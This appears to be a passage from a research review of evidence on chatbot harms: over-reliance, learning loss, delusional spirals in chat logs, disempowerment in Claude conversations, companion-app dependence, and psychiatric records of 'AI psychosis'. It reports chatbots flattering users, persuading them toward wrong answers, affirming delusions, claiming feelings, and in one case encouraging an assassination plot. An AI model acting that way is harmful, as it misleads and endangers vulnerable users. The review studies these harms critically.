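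Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny. However, they infer it from people's answers, so someone who checked the chatbot's explanation carefully but missed the mistake would look the same in the data as someone who never checked.

Testing the model alone can reveal a wrong answer but not how often people will catch it, because that depends on the user and on how the product presents its answers.

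### What conversation adds

Unlike a faulty gauge, which only shows a wrong number, a chatbot can explain a wrong answer fluently, state it as confidently as a right one, and respond when the user doubts it.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers told a chatbot which answer to argue for, so that it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Conversation was substantially more persuasive than a static hint that only stated the chatbot's answer. In a comparison with human advisers, participants trusted the chatbot 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants,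 though the researchers did not assign tactics at random.

Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon came to trust the helpful chatbot more than the unhelpful one (67% of the time versus 21%). Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. The questions were hard, and students in a preliminary test answered only 47% correctly when choosing between two options, so participants had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the advice. The chatbot had also been instructed to persuade them, so the results may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary mistake.

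Chatbots also do more kinds of tasks than earlier automation. An autopilot has a limited task, and pilots can learn where it is unreliable. A person may ask the same chatbot about a recipe, a tax form and a chest pain. Good answers about recipes are a poor reason to trust it about chest pain, but it sounds equally confident about both. Jones and colleagues used only reasoning and factual questions, so their experiments can't show how far trust carries over from one kind of task to another.

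### Failing to learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and pupils practiced problems and then took an exam without any help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practice with books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot called GPT Base, or with a tutoring chatbot called GPT Tutor. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The table shows the estimated average scores out of 100.

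| Group | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The pupils who used it did not think they had learned less. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, but they scored about the same as pupils who had only books and notes. A company that relied on users' opinions or practice scores would have missed the harm.

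Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant for help, including complete solutions. The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz afterwards. They also did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent several minutes composing questions.

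The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how to debug. The seven people who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions.

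Both studies used models that companies have since replaced. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used the newer model, GPT-5, and gave it the correct solution to every problem. Participants worked through a series of fraction problems with or without the AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%, but the rules for excluding participants may have left weaker participants in the AI group. A second experiment with a fairer screening test found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%.

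People who had used AI also skipped more problems. The difference was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. Participants received the same pay whether or not they answered correctly, so a student facing an important exam might have tried harder.

However, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped people learn. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI, and had a GPT-4o account open, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards than those who were not. They were still 3.9 points ahead a week later, when neither group could use AI.

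The table compares the experiments in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning that people who had used AI did worse.

| Experiment | Model | Participants analyzed | Test without AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | GPT-4 | 839 pupils in three groups | Same session | −0.19 |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | 52 programmers | Same session | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (second experiment) | GPT-5 | 585 adults | Immediately | −0.20 |
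| Liu and colleagues, reading | GPT-5 | 168 adults | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mainly GPT-4o | 211 students | Immediately | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mainly GPT-4o | 211 students | One week later | +0.21 |

Differences in how people used the AI may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's students most often asked for explanations, and they spent more of their time reading and searching and less writing. Only 9% of the AI users mainly had the chatbot do the work, and the advantage their essays had gained from AI was gone a week later. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, 61% of the AI group mostly asked for answers. When they later worked without help, they solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People in both studies chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons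 are weaker evidence than the randomized ones.

The tasks also differed. A student can learn facts about gene editing from a clear explanation, but learning to solve equations takes practice, which the student misses when a chatbot supplies the solution.

None of these experiments tests a model released in 2026. The newest model in the table is GPT-5, from August 2025. There is some reason to expect similar results from newer models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Liu and colleagues' assistant already had every correct solution, so a more accurate model would not have changed what it could offer.

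### Changing the chatbot's instructions

Bastani and colleagues came close to changing a single product feature, because GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model and chat window and differed only in their hidden instructions. Laziness alone can't explain why pupils did worse with GPT Base, since the GPT Tutor group would have included equally lazy pupils. The redesign removed nearly all of the harm, so the harm was at least partly due to the design.

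The instructions differed in two ways, though. GPT Tutor was told to give hints instead of full solutions, and it was also given the correct answers and a list from teachers of common pupil mistakes. GPT Base had neither the answers nor the list, and when Bastani and colleagues asked it to solve the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors might have taught pupils the wrong methods.

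If GPT Base's errors had made pupils do worse on the exam, the effect should have been largest on questions where it had used faulty logic on the matching practice problem. The researchers compared the exam questions with the practice problems and found no significant effect of this kind. Most pupils had simply asked for the answer, which suggests that they copied it without engaging with the method. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards. Whether an assistant withholds the full answer therefore seems to matter more than whether its answers are correct.

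Limiting a chatbot to hints may also be harder outside a classroom. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, staff kept pupils from opening other websites, but a pupil at home who is tired of hints can switch to an ordinary chatbot. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A general-purpose chatbot also can't easily distinguish someone who wants to learn fractions from someone who just needs to adjust a recipe and would find hints annoying.

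Unlike emotional dependence, this harm appears quickly. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so a developer could run a similar experiment with paid volunteers before releasing a product. The developer would have to test the volunteers after taking the chatbot away, because their work improves while they have it.

### Losing a skill

Randomized experiments show that chatbots can cause people to accept wrong answers and can keep them from learning. None of the experiments above shows that people lost a skill they already had.

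Liu and colleagues came closest to showing skill loss. People who had mostly asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on a test they took at the start, while the control group's scores hardly changed. But the control group had just practiced on 11 problems without help, and the final problems differed from those in the first test. A few minutes with a chatbot is also unlikely to make an adult forget how to subtract fractions. The people who asked for answers may instead have become less willing to make the effort. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

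The evidence for lasting skill loss comes mainly from other technologies. Bastani and colleagues note that over-reliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it less. Shaw and Nave, like Liu and colleagues, cite an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which linked doctors' use of AI to worse performance when they worked without it. That AI was not a chatbot, and the researchers did not assign it at random.

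Some research on workplace AI has found skill gains rather than losses. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones. Experienced people may learn from an assistant's drafts because they can already tell good work from bad.

An employer introducing a chatbot gradually could check whether it causes skill loss by choosing at random which teams get it first and testing everyone without it at the start and after six months. If the first teams' scores fell relative to the others', the chatbot would be the likely cause.

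### Is it irrational to rely on a system that is usually right?

One objection to this research is that relying on a good tool is sensible. Few people check a calculator's long division, and many don't want to be able to do it themselves. Shaw and Nave's results partly support this objection. In their first experiment, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. Participants also had no particular reason to expect the chatbot's mistakes, which the researchers had planted.

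The chatbot's benefit depended on how hard people would have tried without it. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback, the average was 63% with the chatbot and 64% without it.

Whether it is worth checking an answer depends on what is at stake. Checking pays when:

e × d × L > c

Here e is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the time lost to an error that slips through, and c is the time a check takes. As an invented example, suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes 30 minutes. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes on average, slightly more than it takes. If a new model is wrong only 3% of the time, a check saves about 0.7 minutes, so a sensible user stops checking.

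Over 1,000 answers, the old model makes 100 errors and the user misses 20 of them. The new model makes 30 errors and the user misses all 30. Although the user misses more errors with the better model, they lose only 900 minutes to errors, compared with 2,600 minutes to errors and checking with the old model, so this is not over-reliance.

Relying on a chatbot becomes over-reliance when the user carries the habit over to questions where a mistake would do far more harm, such as the dose of a drug, or where the model is less accurate. Bastani and colleagues point out that users often can't predict whether a chatbot will do well on a new task, even one similar to a task it just did correctly. An average error rate of 3% could mean 1% on familiar questions and 30% on a few unusual ones, and the user may have no way to tell which are which.

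Rising accuracy also makes the remaining errors harder to catch for other reasons. Obvious mistakes are easiest for developers to find and fix, so the ones that remain are likely to be more plausible. Users also get fewer reminders that the system can fail. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people trusted the chatbot at first and became more cautious only after learning that it had been wrong. In one conversation, a chatbot that had been right four times in a row persuaded a participant to abandon a correct answer.

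People who have delegated the work may also be less able to recognize errors in it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers fell furthest behind in debugging, the skill they would need to check a chatbot's code. This resembles Bainbridge's problem, except that these programmers had never acquired the skill.

These experiments don't show how large the effect would be with today's most accurate models. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Jones and colleagues used chatbots that were always wrong, never wrong or wrong half the time. To measure how vigilance changes as errors become rare, researchers would need to plant mistakes in 10%, 3% and 1% of answers and count how many of them people catch at each rate.

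## What conversation logs and incident reports show

Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment that makes people delusional or drives them into a crisis, so they study chatbot conversations that were not set up for research, and press and court accounts of cases that ended badly. This material comes closer to the most serious harms than any experiment does, but it does not show what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

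### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from a chatbot, by their own account or their family's. The Stanford-led team advertised for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026. It also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred some participants. The team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can show what delusional conversations look like but not how many users have them.

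One participant began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a recurring character after it produced love letters. Another came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand. After reading samples, the team wrote 28 labels for user and chatbot behaviors. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well each relevant label fitted, and the team counted a label as positive if its score was above a cutoff. To check the results, team members labeled 20 messages for each behavior. The table shows how common some of the behaviors were, averaged across participants. It also shows how many of Gemini's positive labels in the check were confirmed by a majority of the human raters.

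| Behavior | Share of the sender's messages | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user's views | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot calls the user or their ideas hugely significant | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

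The figure for claimed feelings looks fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance is probably much too high. In the randomly sampled half of the checked messages, Gemini applied a label 49 times and the human majority only 25 times, so the shares in general may be overestimates.

A larger gap is that the study has no comparison group. Chatbots also praise users who are well, and Moore and colleagues caution that their labels describe these participants and can't be used to tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones. To learn which replies matter, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well.

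The participants may also have been vulnerable beforehand. In 15 of the 19 logs, Gemini labeled at least five messages as reporting a past or present mental disorder, including self-diagnosed ones. Human raters confirmed only six of ten such labels, so this count is rough. In 16 logs, it found at least five messages about feeling alone, though isolation could be a result of chatbot use as well as a reason for it.

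All 19 people in the logs treated the chatbot as sentient, and nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of traveling faster than light. Downer's account of accidents predicts this kind of repetition among strangers, whereas Perrow's predicts a different combination of faults each time. But some of the similarity comes from how the researchers found people, since members of a support group join because they recognize their own experience in other people's. The logs may also be similar because GPT-4o wrote most of the replies for which the team could identify the model.

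### What came next in the conversation

A log records the order in which things happened. For the participant who hoped to see into the future, the belief grew out of the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics, so the participant did not bring it to the conversation. This is good evidence that the chatbot supplied the content of the delusion, but it doesn't show that the participant would have stayed well without the chatbot.

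Moore and colleagues also looked for behavior associated with longer conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. They also continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages might keep people talking, or these subjects might be more likely to come up in long conversations.

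The analysis can't separate these explanations, because it compares messages at the same relative point in a conversation. Halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left and one of 100 messages has 50, so the result means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. To find out whether romantic messages prolong a conversation, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's replies at random and see how long people stayed.

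A similar problem affects the finding that chatbots returned users' affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline. The baseline covers every participant, including those who discussed physics, so part of the difference comes from comparing romantic conversations with other kinds.

Some of the chatbots' replies were plainly bad, whatever their effect. Participants expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, a count the team checked by hand. In 56.4% of these cases, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help within the next few messages. Gemini labeled the chatbot as encouraging or assisting self-harm in 9.9% of cases, but human raters agreed with only three of the ten such labels they checked.

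### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary use instead of known harm. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, which occurs when a person's beliefs become inaccurate or their judgments and actions stop reflecting their own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, the risk that a conversation would have this effect.

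Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. A conversation in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%), and severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

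The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a model that rated every severe conversation as moderate could also reach that figure. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people rarely return to a conversation to report regret. That is plausible, but with events this rare, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations could make the figures too high.

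When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it tended to agree too readily with what they already thought or to sound certain about something unknowable, such as another person's motives, and seldom invented things. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the distortion grew during the exchange, which is consistent with the proposed feedback loop.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share of thumbs-up votes was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which the user had adopted a false belief. It was below average when the user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. Users can mark down a harm only if they notice it, and someone who has just accepted a false belief thinks they have learned something.

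A company that trained directly on these votes might make the problem worse. Anthropic's reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not simply copy users' preferences. When the researchers used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to the same prompt, the share of disempowering replies changed little, so the model neither strongly rewarded such replies nor discouraged them.

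Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was steepest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Because the increase took several months, its link to the new models is less clear than the link between Replika's update and the surge of distress that followed it. More vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

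### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users, which would make these groups about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some people may belong to both.

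To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matching conversations. In the announcement, OpenAI gives no error rates for this system but explains that a system sensitive enough to catch most real cases of something rare will also produce false alarms.

An example with invented numbers shows how much detection errors can matter. Suppose that 300 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 240 real cases and about 500 false ones. Together they are about 0.07% of users, but only a third of the people flagged would have shown the signs. A system that missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms could produce the same percentage if more users really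 showed the signs.

A weekly figure is also not enough to work out how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.4 million if a tenth of the group were new each week.

### Why a share of users is not a share harmed

Even an accurate estimate would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed. People had psychotic and manic episodes before chatbots existed, and many of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have them without it. If one adult in 1,000 would show signs in a given week without ChatGPT (another invented figure), we would expect 800,000 of its users to show them, more than the 560,000 in the estimate. The difference would not mean that ChatGPT protects people, since many people who are ill never mention it to a chatbot.

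Estimating harm requires a comparison, and OpenAI was well placed to compare its users before and after a product change. It announced the estimates alongside an update to GPT-5 that, by its own measurements, had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It did not report whether fewer users showed signs of psychosis or mania after the update. A drop would have been some evidence that the earlier replies had been making people worse, although it could also have happened because users stopped confiding in a chatbot that kept suggesting they see a doctor.

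The figure for emotional attachment can't simply reflect a condition that the population already has, because nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence. But the loneliness behind the attachment may have begun before the person started using ChatGPT.

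### Companion chats that users donated

*From Reliance to Overreliance* examines attachment in more detail, using 114 conversation histories from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. These users came from a survey of 303 people about their attachment to the apps, so they were not selected for having suffered harm. But only 167 of the 303 agreed to share their conversations, and those with the most troubling conversations may have declined.

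Three to five people read each history, looking for 14 behaviors that might indicate emotional over-reliance and 35 kinds of harm connected with the chatbot. At least one of the behaviors appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm appeared in 12 histories, or 10.5%.

Much of the behavior behind the 63.2% figure is fairly ordinary. The most common was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which occurred in 58 histories, followed by confiding in it about one's private life, in 35. Only five histories suggested that the user felt no need to talk to others, and only one showed the user returning compulsively.

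The definition of harm is broad too. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. His anguish at not being heard counts as harm, but it has little to do with dependence. Another participant's sadness is closer to dependence. While venting to a chatbot about a relationship, this person reflected that there seemed to be no one else to talk to. The chatbot may have made that loneliness more obvious without causing it.

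Most of these histories were also too short to show dependence developing. Among donors whose files had usable dates, half had histories covering no more than a few hours. *From Reliance to Overreliance* is therefore better evidence of how people talk to companion apps than of how months of use affect users.

### What incident databases record

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases of reported AI failures. They defined an AI agent broadly, so the incidents involve systems ranging from companion chatbots to driving software. They identified 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They put 54 incidents, about 8%, under unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency.

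In 49 of the 54 cases, the system had little autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each step. Wang and colleagues conclude that emotional dependency requires only repeated conversation. The other five cases include a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months before a fatal crash. Autopilot ran for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Bainbridge and others described this over-reliance in earlier automation, so the category combines an inherited failure with attachment to chatbots. Delusion reinforcement is not one of the 12 types.

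The 8% is a share of publicly reported incidents, and what gets reported depends on what journalists consider news. A database is likely to include a teenager's death but not someone's gradual withdrawal from friends. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 entries they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that their search missed about 230 in total.

Wang and colleagues argue that the same model can fail in different ways on the same task, depending on how a company deploys it. If so, testing the model alone will miss some failures. But their incidents involve different products over ten years, and the models also changed in that time, so they can't separate the effect of deployment from that of the model. They propose tests that would keep the model and the task the same while varying how much the system does between user interactions.

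### The death of Sewell Setzer III

One of the 54 incidents concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

In their summary of the database entry, Wang and colleagues write that he formed a romantic attachment to one of the app's chatbots over ten months and grew isolated from family and friends, even as his mother tried to limit his use. They attribute only one claim to the lawsuit, that the chatbot had been "fueling his obsessive attachment". *From Reliance to Overreliance* presents more of the story as the mother's allegation, including the attachment itself and his withdrawal from offline activities. People summarizing a case like this can easily restate allegations as facts, and a researcher who counts database entries may not notice.

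In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the case before trial, so no court decided which of the allegations were true or whether the chatbot caused the death.

Even if the whole account is accurate, the order of events fits more than one explanation. The chatbot may have drawn him away from other people. Or he may have turned to it because he was already withdrawing, and it may then have made things worse. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the full conversations, evidence about his mental health before April 2023, and information about what else was happening in his life.

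Incident databases could help more with such questions if their entries recorded the user's earlier mental health, hours of use and product version. Researchers could then check whether cases cluster after a particular update, which no single case can show.

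## What patient records and case reports show about chatbots and psychosis

Psychiatrists often have information that incident databases lack, because they examine the patient, ask about earlier illness, drugs and sleep, and talk to relatives. Their notes are therefore a better guide to whether someone was ill before using a chatbot heavily. This matters most for psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, usually through delusions or hallucinations. A psychotic patient who talks to ChatGPT all night may have fallen ill because of it, for other reasons, or both.

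### Four roles for a chatbot

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous classified cases by the role the chatbot plays. Torous, a psychiatrist who specializes in psychosis, explained the scheme in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). He complained that people apply the label "AI psychosis" to any case involving AI. The last column of the table relates each role to the distinction between created failures and revealed vulnerabilities.

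| Role | What the chatbot does | Created or revealed? |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them | Created, if the person would otherwise have stayed well |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms the person already has | Created, as a matter of degree |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user and encourages risky acts | Often both: the belief may be older, but the plan is new |
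| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | Usually revealed |

Torous's example of the object role is a person developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. His example of the amplifier role is a patient who is managing a mental illness well until a romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night and away from other people. His example of the co-author role is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. A chatbot had supported the teenager's claim to be an assassin and encouraged him to act on the idea.

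The catalyst role is the hardest to establish. Nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode, so the lack of one doesn't show that a patient would have stayed well. Torous also describes the role more strictly, as a case in which the person was otherwise unlikely to develop the illness, and a doctor can seldom be sure of that. The roles can also overlap, since a chatbot that a patient believes to be divine may be agreeing with everything the patient writes. A researcher who records only the object role for that patient may miss harm the chatbot caused.

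### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, so they searched the center's records. Bergson and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the study covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care from December 1, 2022, the day after ChatGPT launched, to April 15, 2026.

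For the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the team searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded irrelevant records and patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the remaining notes, decided whether each patient had AI psychosis, and assigned the chatbot one of the four roles. The search left 73 patients in three groups.

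| Group | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis are 0.013% of the 215,712 people in the study, or about one in 7,700. The study included patients treated for any mental health problem, and many of them may never have used a chatbot, so this is not the rate among people with psychosis or among chatbot users.

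According to Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, the chatbot was an amplifier for 18 of the 28 patients (64%), the object of the delusion for six (21%) and a catalyst for three. If each patient received one label, the chatbot was a co-author for the one remaining patient.

Of the 28 patients, 18 were amplifier cases and 17 were having a first episode, so at least seven were both. In these patients, the "existing" symptoms that the chatbot amplified were part of a first episode that was just beginning or still under way. Some people with early symptoms never develop a full psychotic illness, so we can't assume that all these patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

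Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because their experiences confuse them and they are "hungry for answers". The difference in first episodes fits this idea, but it could also arise because people having a first episode are often young, and young people may use chatbots more. Doctors may also question a new patient more thoroughly than one they have treated for years. All 73 patients were in the study because their notes mentioned AI, so the comparison can't show how much chatbot use raises anyone's risk.

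The study also covers only one medical center, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system.

### Delusions about AI without a conversation

Among the Vanderbilt patients, delusions about AI with no recorded chatbot use were as common as AI psychosis. People can get the idea that an AI is watching or controlling them from the news, films or other people. These cases suggest that someone can develop a delusion about AI without ever talking to a chatbot, so a delusion about ChatGPT is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it.

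The number may be too high, because some patients with no recorded use may have used a chatbot without anyone asking about it. Even so, the comparison shows why a count of AI-themed delusions would be a poor measure of harm. It would include people whom no chatbot had influenced and miss people whose chatbot had strengthened a delusion about something else, such as the neighbors.

### Did GPT-4o make such cases more common?

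Of the 28 AI psychosis cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues noted that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after the release. The probability of 24 or more by chance is only about 1 in 800, so recorded cases almost certainly became more frequent.

However, an even spread is the wrong comparison, because many more people were using chatbots in 2026 than in December 2022. If use had grown steadily from zero over the study period and each user's risk had stayed the same, about 23 of the 28 cases would have come after May 2024. These assumptions are simplified, but they show that growth in use could explain almost the whole pattern, even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than earlier models.

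Growing awareness would have pushed the numbers in the same direction, since doctors who had read about AI psychosis were more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answers. The period after May 2024 also includes more than GPT-4o. OpenAI's most sycophantic update came almost a year later and lasted only days, and GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. The search term "ChatGPT" identified 15 of the 28 patients, so some of the others may have used a different product.

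The patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use could be a better comparison group. Public interest in AI and more careful note-taking should increase their numbers too, but a more sycophantic model should not. If AI psychosis rose much faster than these other delusions after May 2024, growing awareness would be a less likely explanation. To separate the effect of GPT-4o from growth in use, researchers would also need to know how many patients were using each model.

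### The Danish records

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. His team later searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, looking for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the words appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and that chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 of them.

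Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The team's criteria for possible harm included delusions that were merely about the chatbot, so the chatbot may not have affected the illness of some of the 11. The team also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

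Eleven patients in 54,000 is about one in 4,900, compared with one in 7,700 at Vanderbilt. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but such cases were rare in the notes in both places. They became more frequent over time in Denmark. Østergaard attributes part of that rise to greater awareness among staff, which may also explain part of the similar rise at Vanderbilt.

### What the notes leave out

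Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". Nobody had systematically asked his team's patients about chatbots, and a search of medical notes can find only what someone wrote down. Patients may also mention that they use a chatbot without revealing what they tell it, a gap that *The Parallel Consultation* describes as missing clinical evidence. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose that doctors take a "technological history", asking which chatbots a patient uses, for how long and how late at night, whether the patient thinks the chatbot is conscious, and what happens when they stop. With consent, doctors would also read the transcripts.

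Patient records probably miss some kinds of cases more than others. Clinicians will mention ChatGPT in their notes if a patient says it has chosen them as a prophet, but they may not if the patient has spent weeks discussing a cheating spouse with it. A recorded case also isn't necessarily one that a chatbot caused. The Vanderbilt and Danish totals may therefore undercount patients who used chatbots while ill and overcount patients whom chatbots harmed.

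After reading about AI psychosis in the news, Torous expected many patients with it to come to his clinic, but they never did. This counts against a large increase in psychosis but not a small one. If a clinic normally sees 200 new patients with psychosis a year, chance alone would often move that number up or down by about 14, so nobody would notice if chatbots added ten. Across a whole country, the same 5% increase could mean thousands of people.

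### A woman looking for her brother

A case report covers only one patient, but in far more detail. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood). She had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She also understood well how language models work.

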